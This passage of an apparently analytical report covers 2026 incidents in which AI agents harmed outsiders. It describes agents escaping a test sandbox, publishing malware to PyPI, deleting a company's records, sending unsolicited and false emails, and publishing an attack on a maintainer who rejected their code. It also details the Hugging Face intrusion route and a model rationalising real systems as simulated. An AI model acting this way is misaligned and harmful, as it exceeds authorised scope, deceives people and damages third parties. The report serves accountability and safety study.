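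Anthropic's July report gives two reasons why the model concluded that the environment was staged. The model did not recognise the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for a website's identity) behind its connections, although they were genuine. It also took the systems' 2026 date as proof. The second reason is particularly weak because people always use a model some time after its training data ends, so a date later than the model expects is normal.

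From then on, the model mostly took evidence that the environment was real as a sign that the simulation was good. After finding a number of real domains, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment." When the vendors' scanners began installing its package, it treated them as a scripted part of the exercise. This kind of reasoning is almost impossible to refute. Five times, the model also noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real, but never while it was considering a harmful action.

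To measure how far this reasoning departed from the evidence, Anthropic showed the result of each action, without the rest of the run, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, or about 1 percent of all actions. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72 percent of actions and did not address the question in the remaining 27 percent.

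The gap is too large to dismiss, but some of it probably comes from the prompt. The copies were given only the results, whereas the testers had directly told the model in the run that there was no internet access. Giving weight to that statement was reasonable at first, but much less so as contrary evidence built up and the model never ran a systematic test of where it was.

In a second experiment, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to the plan, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online. This decline is harder to explain by the prompt, which was the same throughout. The model had also been dealing with real websites the whole time, which should have made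 it more likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems.

In one of these exchanges, at action 81, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, the model replied that 5 percent had been "a lazy hedge" and lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent at most. It changed the estimate to fit the action, which is good evidence that the goal of finishing the task was shaping what it wrote about the risk.

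It is much less certain whether the model in some sense knew the environment was real. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the tool's description indicated that it was real. In one example, the model reasoned about installing a library from the simulation's package index to connect to a database, while the tool described the database as real and reachable over the internet. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats these findings as only weakly suggestive.

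Anthropic changed its interpretation between the two reports. In July, it wrote that Claude "believed" the registry was part of the simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written. It now describes the run as reckless and the model's reasoning as biased, based partly on re-runs with altered evidence. The later interpretation is better supported. The open connection was the testers' mistake, but a false belief about the network doesn't explain why the model's estimate of the risk fell when someone questioned it.

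Outsiders can check much of this in a lightly redacted transcript. Anthropic promised on 30 July to release it within a week, and announced the release in its September report. In *Edition 14* of a newsletter, the journalist Hakan (2026) reports that the transcript runs to 1,022 pages and recommends reading it but skipping the code.

### Victims that nobody chose

Willison called this the most concerning of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. In its first report, Anthropic rated the theft of production data in another case as more serious. The PyPI case did less known damage, but it exposed people whom neither the model nor its testers could have identified beforehand.

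When an agent attacks a chosen target, people may be able to protect the victim because its name or address appears in the test's design or the agent's plans. In this case, there was no name or address to notice. Anthropic writes that the model did not know the security company existed when it uploaded the package. The company became a victim later, when its scanner installed the code. Only a decision not to upload the package could have protected it.

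This also makes a list of permitted targets a weak safeguard. Mythos 5 aimed its package at a user of the fictional company, so it could have classed the attack as permitted. To protect outsiders, a rule would have to forbid publishing to any public registry, regardless of the intended target.

The first machines to run the code belonged to companies that look for malware professionally. This was lucky, because their scanners are built to handle hostile packages and were better prepared than an ordinary developer's laptop would have been. Anthropic reports stolen credentials from only one of the 15. But the luck depended on how quickly PyPI acted, because the longer a package stays up, the more likely it is that someone who isn't expecting malware will install it.

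Firms not involved in the incident also had to respond to it. Anthropic did not name the affected vendor, and its description fitted many companies. Several people asked StepSecurity whether it was the one. StepSecurity had not been notified, but it didn't want to rely on that, so it contacted Anthropic, which confirmed in writing that StepSecurity was not among the affected organisations.

### Which package it was

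Neither of Anthropic's reports names the package or gives the date the model published it, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) uses the day of Anthropic's disclosure as the date of the incident. Other people searched public records for the package.

The first candidate for the package in Anthropic's report was anthropickit. Its entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, OSV's *MAL-2026-5755* (2026), dates from 14 June. During installation, the package tried to collect private login keys and any stored settings whose names suggested passwords or tokens, and send them to an outside address. The security firm Corgea proposed the match and noted that Aikido, another security firm, had independently reached the same view. Corgea called the match highly plausible but added that Anthropic had not confirmed it.

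The match between anthropickit and the package Anthropic described was always weak, since many malicious packages steal credentials. Corgea also noticed that anthropickit's code would fail on any machine without a particular add-on library, but cited Anthropic's 15 affected systems as evidence that this flaw had not prevented real compromise. That reasoning assumes the two packages are the same, which is the point in question. Anthropic later reported that the model had published three versions of its package, which further weakens the match because OSV lists only one version of anthropickit.

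A better candidate is mlflow-ui. Hakan learned of it on 6 September from a document identifying it, which a member called Boyd had posted in an online group that searches for traces of AI agents. Hakan then checked PyPI's public records, which show that someone created the package on 18 July and that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. Download statistics for that day show 19 downloads with pip, the standard Python installer. The download count fits reasonably well with 15 systems, since one system can download a package more than once, and the 18 minutes fit with Anthropic's corrected figure of less than an hour.

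Hakan writes without qualification that Boyd was right but cites no confirmation from Anthropic, so the identification should count as likely but unconfirmed. If it is correct, the model published the package five days before Anthropic began the review that uncovered it.

The name mlflow-ui also makes a mistaken installation more likely, because it resembles that of mlflow, a real package with about 778,000 downloads on the same day. Hakan calculates that if one percent of that day's mlflow users had installed the malicious package instead, the model would have collected about 7,800 sets of credentials. The one percent is only an illustration and is probably far too high, since a request to install mlflow does not install mlflow-ui.

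According to Anthropic, the model took the package's name from the exercise's setup document. So if the package was mlflow-ui, whoever wrote that document chose a name similar to a popular package's and left it free for anyone to register. Corgea advises organisations to reserve package names before mentioning them in documents or prompts, especially where AI agents may act on them. If the testers had reserved the name, Mythos 5 could not have published under it.

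The wrong identification also has practical consequences. Corgea told defenders to search their systems for anthropickit and to treat any machine that had installed it as compromised. That is still sound advice about a malicious package, but it would not help anyone find mlflow-ui. If Claude did not publish anthropickit, someone else did, and blaming an AI test draws attention away from that person.

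## Break-ins at companies and platforms outside the test

Claude Mythos 5 got into a security company's database because the company's scanner had installed the model's package. In most of the other break-ins of 2026, agents attacked the victims' systems directly. The largest attack was on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

### How agents got into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face (2026) announced in *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the machines that run its live service. The company did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack after escaping the isolated environment of a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, and were looking for material about that evaluation.

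OpenAI describes the agents' route in its technical report. On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and passed them to other agents. The accounts had permission to upload material.

Hugging Face has servers that open uploaded datasets and return their first rows. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a format that lets a file keep some of its data in a separate file. This dataset pointed to private files on the server that would process it. When the server opened the dataset, it returned the contents of those files, which included credentials for live systems.

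At that point the agents could only read. Later the same day they used another flaw to make the server run code hidden in a dataset's configuration, which let them give it commands. One agent built a remote-control tool for this. A script on each compromised server checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there.

The agents ran code on 41 of these servers and moved further in from there, taking full control of at least one underlying machine and gaining the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster (a group of machines managed together). OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours to get from the first command on one server to high-level access in several clusters. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, source code and staff messaging platform.

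On 13 July, agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft pull request. This triggered the repository's automatic checks, which ran code that sent a signal over the network. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a release. If it had, the attack could have spread to users of the company's software, which is what AISI's agent tried to achieve with myNetwork. Hugging Face checked its published packages and found them clean.

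### How long the attack lasted and how many agents took part

Hugging Face published a longer forensic report on 27 July. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the report traces a campaign of four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face. The agent spent the rest of the time escaping from OpenAI's environment and preparing.

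noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts behind the total of roughly 17,600 actions. About 12,700 fall on 11, 12 and 13 July, the days when the agents were inside, and 7,677 of those on 11 July alone. That was a Saturday.

Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, although accounts based on Hugging Face's logs often refer to a single agent. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an improvised message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. About 95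 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack had also weakened before Hugging Face stopped it. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

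Hugging Face succeeded against a reduced number of agents that had lost their coordinators, and it had no part in that reduction. It is therefore difficult to judge how well the defence would have held against the full group. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the attackers changed routes and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path.

### Which data the agents read and copied

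In its first statement, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. It was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the forensic report counted five datasets in which the agents accessed customer content. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with hacking benchmarks and their solutions. Besides this customer content, the agents saw operational records of searches on the dataset server and reached an internal database, service credentials, production clusters and a small set of source-code repositories.

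According to OpenAI, agents downloaded four private code repositories, a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account, and a separate 16-megabyte archive. The file and the archive both belonged to CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. This fits Hugging Face's description of customer content connected with benchmarks. The theft still harms whoever keeps such material private, because a test measures less once its solutions circulate.

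The more worrying part of OpenAI's account is that copied data ended up in public datasets. One agent encrypted the 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and OpenAI doesn't mention encryption in that case. The remote-control script also uploaded temporary credentials and database results to a public dataset, where agents in other runs read some of them.

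Any visitor to the site could have done the same while the files were online. It is unclear from OpenAI's account of the attack whether anyone did. The description of the stolen data as limited may be accurate for what the agents took but understate how many people could have seen it.

Outsiders can check only some of this. Both companies brought in specialists, including the security firm CrowdStrike on OpenAI's side, but both have reasons to present the damage as small. Wijk and colleagues had access to more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the compromise. Their independent findings are therefore strong evidence of how the agents behaved but much weaker evidence of what Hugging Face lost.

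### What the response cost

According to Hugging Face's disclosure, staff worked around the clock to close the flaws, rebuild compromised machines and replace stolen credentials. They then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and tightened the controls on their clusters. The company also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. The disclosure gives no figure for the money or working hours spent.

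How much work Hugging Face had to do depended much more on what the agents could reach than on what they copied. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists credentials taken from servers in four regions, including those for databases, messaging, code and cloud services. Hugging Face had to treat each one as unsafe, whether or not an agent had used it.

Some of the work fell on users. Hugging Face recommended that they replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This takes each person a few minutes, or much longer if a token is built into a company's software. No report of the damage includes this work.

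To investigate the attack, Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands and could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. OpenAI had turned off such filters for the models that attacked Hugging Face.

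Wijk and colleagues estimate that their investigation, which covered only the agents' behaviour, used about $400,000 worth of AI services in six days. OpenAI provided these free of charge. The figure gives some idea of how expensive such an investigation can be, but it can't be used to estimate the cost of Hugging Face's own analysis, which was a different task using different records.

The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and commit $100 million worth of computing power. "Billing" is misleading, because Delangue asked for the computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences. The figure is not an estimate of what the company lost.

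### Other people caught up in the attack

Before they reached Hugging Face, the agents took over an application on Modal, a cloud computing service. A Modal customer was using the application to run CyberGym and had left it open to anyone, with no password required. The agents gained full control of the customer's container and used it as a base for reaching other services.

Modal has confirmed that its platform and the isolation between customers were "not compromised in any way," which is good news for its other customers. However, one customer's application was still used to launch an attack on another company.

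From 9 to 13 July, the agents also stored stolen credentials and attack code in a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls only Organization 1. They had a credential that the user had exposed publicly. OpenAI found no effect on the organisation beyond this account. The user could still have faced unpleasant consequences, since anyone tracing the attack would have found that account first, and Hugging Face's investigators did come across it.

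The owners of the 14 Hugging Face accounts had also made a mistake by letting their credentials become public, but that did not give anyone permission to use them.

Some people were affected without any break-in. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents spent much of 10 July trying to open Hugging Face accounts and asking for access to private datasets. A few requests were approved, probably by people who had no idea the requests came from an AI agent in a security test. These approvals don't count as unauthorised access in the usual technical sense, so counting only unauthorised access would miss some of the people a test has affected.

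### Intrusions during ordinary tasks

Claims Journal reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities in May, nearly two months before the main attack (*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026).

OpenAI's technical report describes two episodes. On 13 May, during training, an agent could not get a protein database file it needed. After searching public sources, it looked for the file on Hugging Face using a user's exposed token. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens, created a repository with them and set up a web proxy, a relay for reaching other sites.

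OpenAI has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July break-in, and says the activity was part of unrelated research. One may not have led to the other, but agents used strangers' leaked credentials on the same platform both times. The agent looking for the protein file had not been told to hack anything.

Agents also probed data providers during ordinary retrieval tasks, according to a study by Cable and colleagues that Lemieux and Abouzeid cite. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe the targets as public data providers in one place and as government data services in another.

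The evidence linking the probing to a particular developer is weak. In their abstract, Lemieux and Abouzeid list the probing among the things that agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI did between May and September 2026. In the body of the article, they date the earliest cases to March and name no developer. Neither passage shows who was running the agents. The evidence is stronger for the May episodes at Hugging Face because OpenAI had the agents' records and has said that the agents were its own.

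Probing a public service for weaknesses is less serious than breaking in, because the agent may find none and take nothing. The provider still has to deal with the traffic, and its security staff cannot easily tell a misguided search for a data file from preparation for an attack.

### The company with the same name as a fictional target

Anthropic's most serious case of data theft came from the name match in one of Irregular's exercises, which led Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a real company in four runs. Anthropic reported in July that the model had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

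In a summary of the incidents in its September report, Anthropic states that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July report mentions no deletion. Reading data exposes the people it describes, but deleting it can also stop the affected company's service from working properly. A company that knows only about the theft would have no reason to check for missing records.

The four runs were not connected, so the company faced the same attack repeatedly. Anthropic says each run across its incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. The model therefore worked for at least 40 hours across the four runs, though it spent some of that time on the simulated target.

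In every run, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the system was real but carried on. According to Anthropic's later analysis, the model assumed the company was a permitted target because it was reachable from the exercise network and the name matched. The prompt did not say which systems were in scope. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the transcript with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear list of permitted systems might well have protected this company, even with the internet connection open.

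### The scan of 9,000 targets

An unreleased Anthropic research model could not reach its fictional target, so it looked for alternatives and scanned about 9,000 systems on the internet. It then broke into one company's web application. It obtained credentials from an exposed debug page, which developers use to find faults, and used SQL injection, a common attack in which someone enters database commands where an application expects ordinary input.

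Neither technique is new or difficult. A human attacker could also have found the company's weaknesses, but the company became a victim only because the model was searching widely for systems it could break into. Anthropic's count of affected organisations excludes the owners of the other systems the model scanned. That is reasonable, since scans are common and most do no damage, but the scanning shows that one run can reach many strangers' systems.

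The model stopped after it noticed that the compromised system was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. In July, Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign. The model was the newest of the three in that report and the only one that stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

The September report gives much less reason for optimism. Early in the run, the model spent considerable time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was connected to a complete replica of it. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases. Anthropic now says it may have been luck that the model stopped in the original run.

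### The January case and the single disclosures by OpenAI and Meta

The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents was the last to become public. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic's first review missed the transcripts because it relied on an AI agent's search. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR.

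Anthropic has notified the affected parties but has published very little about what happened to them. Its preliminary view is that the case is no more severe than the other three, but it has not studied this one in the same depth, and its view could change, as it did for the July cases. The failed attempt to abort also deserves an explanation. If the model was trying to stop and had no way to do so, a simple exit from the exercise might have prevented the break-in.

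OpenAI and Meta each disclosed one more break-in at a real website during an Irregular exercise. Meta's case most resembles Opus 4.7's deletion of records, because the model changed the site's database.

### How the cases compare

The table covers the break-ins for which OpenAI or Anthropic has described the victim's side in at least some detail, and the January case.

| Victim | What agents took or changed | Did the victim notice? | Still undisclosed |
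|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Credentials, private code, content from five customer datasets | Yes | Cost; whether strangers copied data left in public |
| Modal's customer | Control of one application | Unclear; Hugging Face alerted Modal | Customer's name |
| User of Organization 1 | Use of the account to store stolen material | Unclear | Names of the user and the organisation |
| Company with a fictional target's name | Credentials and user data; deleted records | Apparently not | Company's name |
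| Company found by scanning | Access to a web application | Apparently not | Company's name |
| Victims of the January run | Unauthorised access | Unclear | Names; what the model took |

"Apparently not" reflects a small gap in Anthropic's evidence, because one of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by July may have been the security company in the PyPI case.

Hugging Face noticed the attack on it, probably in part because hundreds of agents took thousands of actions there. The company also had an AI system sorting through its security alerts. Anthropic's models worked alone and used weak passwords and other basic openings, which is much easier to overlook. A quiet break-in at a small company may therefore go unnoticed for longer than a conspicuous one at a large platform, even if the data lost are just as sensitive.

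Outsiders also learn less when the victim stays silent. Hugging Face published its own account before OpenAI had identified its agents as the attackers, so readers can compare the two companies' versions. Anthropic has withheld its victims' names and most of the transcripts to protect the organisations. That is a fair reason, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's description, and the company's first description of the Opus 4.7 case left out the deleted records.

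## Unsolicited emails, code submissions and bug reports

An agent can burden strangers without breaking into their systems, because someone has to spend time checking whether each email, pull request or bug report is worthwhile. The best-documented cases come from open-ended experiments on the public internet.

### The AI Village emails

The non-profit Sage has run one such experiment, AI Village, since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and shares a group chat with the others, and most weeks Sage gives them a new goal. Sage also gives them email accounts, to see how well they handle real-world tasks such as running a shop or organising an event.

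In autumn 2025 the agents' goals included reducing global poverty and creating a popular daily puzzle game. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Most of the emails contained false statements. Heifer International, the only charity that answered, lost a little time turning the agents down twice. The agents then falsely told other charities that Heifer had validated their tool, and eventually that it was using the tool around the world.

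On 22 December, Sage told ten agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. In practice, the agents mostly counted the thank-you emails they sent, and checked their "Sent" folders to confirm they had gone out. The project's page, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), puts the number of emails in the hundreds. It also gives a running total of 157 acts by Christmas Day, but it is unclear whether that covers one agent or all of them, and Claude wrote the day-by-day account. The page mentions one reply confirming that an email was welcome, from a woman with a chair-caning business.

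Many of the recipients were well-known programmers. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, to thank him for four decades of work. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the project's public logs. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes on GitHub, which can reveal an email address even when a person's profile hides it. It sent the email about six minutes later.

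Pike wrote on the social network Bluesky, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." He attacked AI companies for the damage he thinks they do to the planet and society, and for having their machines thank him for striving for simpler software. Two other recipients complained to the agents directly. Dan Abramov told them that spamming people is not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop."

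Willison objected mainly that the experiment took up the time of people who had nothing to do with it. He thought Sage had missed this in November when it wrote about the false statements in the earlier emails, since even an accurate email to a stranger would have been unsolicited. He also criticised Sage for signing the emails with the model's name, which led some people to blame Anthropic even though it had no part in the project. The email to Pike ended with a notice that conversations with the agent go online by default, so anyone who replied to complain would have supplied more material for the experiment.

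Binksmith, one of the project's creators, answered Willison on Twitter. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but accepted that Pike had had a strongly negative experience and that others had reacted worse than Sage expected. Sage changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited email, and Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have done so when the agents first wrote to charities. The agents then began preparing contributions to open-source projects, and Sage banned GitHub pull requests and comments too. Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agents Unsolicited Act of Kindness* reports that Binksmith also defended the experiment, arguing that there is value in observing how agents pursue open-ended goals.

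By mid-2026 Sage had replaced the ban with an approval system. An agent that wants to contact a person must submit the recipient and the text, and a staff member approves the request only if the message would give the recipient "substantial value". Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, explains that the agents often overestimated how useful their messages were or didn't consider usefulness at all. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first.

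This is an improvement because a person now makes the judgement that the agents made badly, but Sage still relies on the agents to ask. As Willison pointed out about the earlier ban, an agent with a browser could register for a free email account elsewhere, so switching off its official account would not be enough.

Other experimenters have given their agents even less guidance about strangers. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces an email from an agent that said it had $4.75 in cryptocurrency and 24 hours to turn it into $10. The agent listed three rules, which covered its operator's identity, forged documents and identity checks, and pretending to be human. None covered unsolicited messages. The email is the only evidence for this set-up, so the details may be wrong.

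### What a message costs the recipient

Strangers need time to judge each message an agent sends, so the total time an experiment takes from them grows with the number of messages. The experimenter may spend no more time on a thousand messages than on ten, since a single instruction can produce either. The time needed to write each message therefore no longer limits how many strangers one person can bother.

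The table is an illustration, and some of its figures are invented. Binksmith puts the cost of AI Village at roughly $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents running 20 hours a week, or about $8 per agent-hour. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 completed an email about every 15 minutes. The range for security reports comes from Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), which says a report can take a maintainer two to eight hours. The other times and the value of $60 for an hour of a person's time are assumptions.

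| Message | Agent's cost | Time to judge it | Value of that time | Time to judge 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you email | $2 (15 minutes) | 1 minute | $1 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Pull request | $8 (1 hour) | 30 minutes | $30 | 50 hours |
| Security report | $8 (1 hour) | 2–8 hours | $120–480 | 200–800 hours |

On these figures, Binksmith was right that the emails wasted little time. Reading 300 of them would take 300 people a minute each, or five hours in total, and each email would cost more to send than to read. Pike's anger had little to do with lost time. Code and bug reports, however, cost more to review than to produce. An agent might spend an hour writing a pull request, at a cost of $8. A person may review it in half an hour, but that time is worth $30.

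The quality of the reports matters as much as their number. Not counting the time to fix flaws, a maintainer spends 20 to 80 hours on reports for every real flaw if one security report in ten is genuine, but about two to nine hours if nine in ten are.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

A calculation like this leaves out the rare case in which an agent responds badly to a refusal. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request proposing a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the request.

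Shambaugh gives his reasons in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code contribution, to limit the burden on its volunteers. The project had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself, and had spent longer testing it and writing it up than the change itself would have taken. He did this so that a new programmer could learn from it, and he considered the effort wasted on an agent. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth including, whoever submitted it.

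The agent researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. It complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of "gatekeeping", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. According to Axios, the agent apologised the next day and promised to read projects' policies before contributing.

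By then the dispute had spread well beyond the project. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its post and not to his own account or the full discussion. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations. Closing the pull request led to days of interviews and corrections, and left false statements about him in circulation.

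The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator wanted to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in a later post, the operator calls the project "a kind of social experiment" and describes the agent's task as finding bugs in scientific software, fixing them and opening pull requests. The operator supervised the agent minimally, and when it mentioned a comment on one of its pull requests, usually answered along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me".

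The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards. The agent's personality file included an instruction not to "stand down" if it was right and a description of it as a "scientific programming God". Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

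The evidence that this was a test is largely the operator's own statement. If the statement is true, the operator ran an agent on real projects to find out what agents can do, which is live internet testing in an informal sense. But the operator describes no measure of success or planned end, and publicly called it an experiment only after the story had spread. Counting the case alongside evaluations by AI developers or government institutes would be misleading. If the possibility to which Shambaugh gives 20 percent is correct, the case was simply harassment by a person using an AI agent.

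The set-up included some precautions. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking but did not protect matplotlib's maintainers. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which made it harder for any of them to notice a problem.

### How large the burden is and how much comes from tests

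Experiments like these produce very little of the AI-written material that open-source projects receive. The chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, estimates that popular projects used to get two or three bug reports a week and that some now get hundreds at once, according to Axios. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws.

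In *Welcome to the Strip Mining Era of OSS Security*, one project's team reports a more modest average of ten security submissions a week since January 2026, most of which read as if a language model had written them. At two to eight hours each, they would take 20 to 80 hours a week. The team describes most of the flaws as minor, so its actual workload may be lower. It also says many of the reports were valid.

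Maintainers' complaints about AI-written reports have changed. In 2025 they mainly objected to reports of flaws that did not exist. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), AI-written reports have since gone from "mostly slop" to high quality. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* supports it, describing Claude Mythos scans of two of the foundation's projects as specific and detailed enough to be useful. It also notes that the number of AI-generated reports from all sources keeps growing.

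Valid reports take time too, and Anthropic's disclosures give some idea of how much work they create. Coopersmith (2026) recorded in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that by 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 that the projects had fixed. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes. Between those dates, it reported about 150 flaws a week and learned of about 23 fixes a week. Anthropic will have missed some fixes, and projects have had little time to act on recent reports. Even so, the number of flaws without a known fix roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458.

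None of these figures separates tests from other uses of AI. The team that receives ten submissions a week describes a wide variety of senders, some hoping for a reward. Anthropic's reports come from a programme to find and fix flaws, and people check them before they go out, so they should not be counted among the incidents where an evaluation reached outsiders. The contributions known to come from experiments are few by comparison: hundreds of emails from AI Village, Rathbun's pull request, and the fraudulent pull request and phishing emails from the AISI test. Stopping every such experiment would barely change the average maintainer's workload.

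This does not excuse the experiments, because they add to the work of people who are already overloaded. A maintainer also cannot tell from a pull request whether its sender is a tester, a student or a criminal, so has to examine each one in the same way.

### Sending reports only to projects that ask

Anthropic's usual policy for unsolicited reports of security flaws, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, is fairly cautious. It commits Anthropic to human review, suggested fixes where possible, and a pace that maintainers can manage. Even so, Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* that several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

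Human review also delays the reports. In the six months to October 2026, Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had checked only about 6,000. On 8 October the company launched OSS Scanner, a free service that skips this review. Projects must enrol, after which the models regularly scan their code and send reports straight to the maintainers.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* limits the service to established projects whose security matters to many users. It notes that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service to projects that keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and want to go further.

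Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, objects that the service moves the work of sorting real flaws from false ones onto the maintainers. He argues that it solves Anthropic's problem and helps the maintainers only if they have time. He is right that the maintainers do the work, but their consent makes a considerable difference because they know what they will receive and can judge whether they have time for it. Rob Pike and the maintainers of matplotlib had no such choice, and the agent ignored matplotlib's published policy.

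Under an opt-in rule, a serious flaw in a project that never enrols may go unreported, and the people who use its software are exposed whether or not its maintainers wanted to hear about it. About 23,000 of the 29,000 possible flaws that Anthropic identified were still waiting for a human check in October. Some of them are certainly real, and a criminal with a capable model could find the same ones. Unrequested reports have also clearly helped. Axios describes how the security company Aisle used its agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, the encryption software that much of the internet relies on.

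This argument strongly supports telling strangers about serious flaws, but it does little to justify letting agents decide when to contact them. A person can check each report before it is sent, as Anthropic does for projects that have not enrolled. Sage adopted a similar rule for AI Village after its agents had sent hundreds of messages and received one confirmed welcome reply.

Experimenters can also argue that some abilities can only be tested on strangers. If an agent may approach only people who already know about the project, their goodwill may explain much of its success at organising an event or selling a product. This is a fair point about realism, but it justifies much less contact than AI Village's agents made. A few dozen messages, each read by a person before it is sent, would show whether an agent can write to a stranger successfully, and volunteers could take part in most of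 the remaining work.

The AI Village agents built a prototype of this arrangement on 26 December, after a member of the public suggested it. It was a web form where people could ask for help, with boxes to confirm consent and a limit on the number of requests. The agents asked Binksmith for permission to launch it but had received no answer by the end of the day.

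## Why agents act against outsiders, and how often

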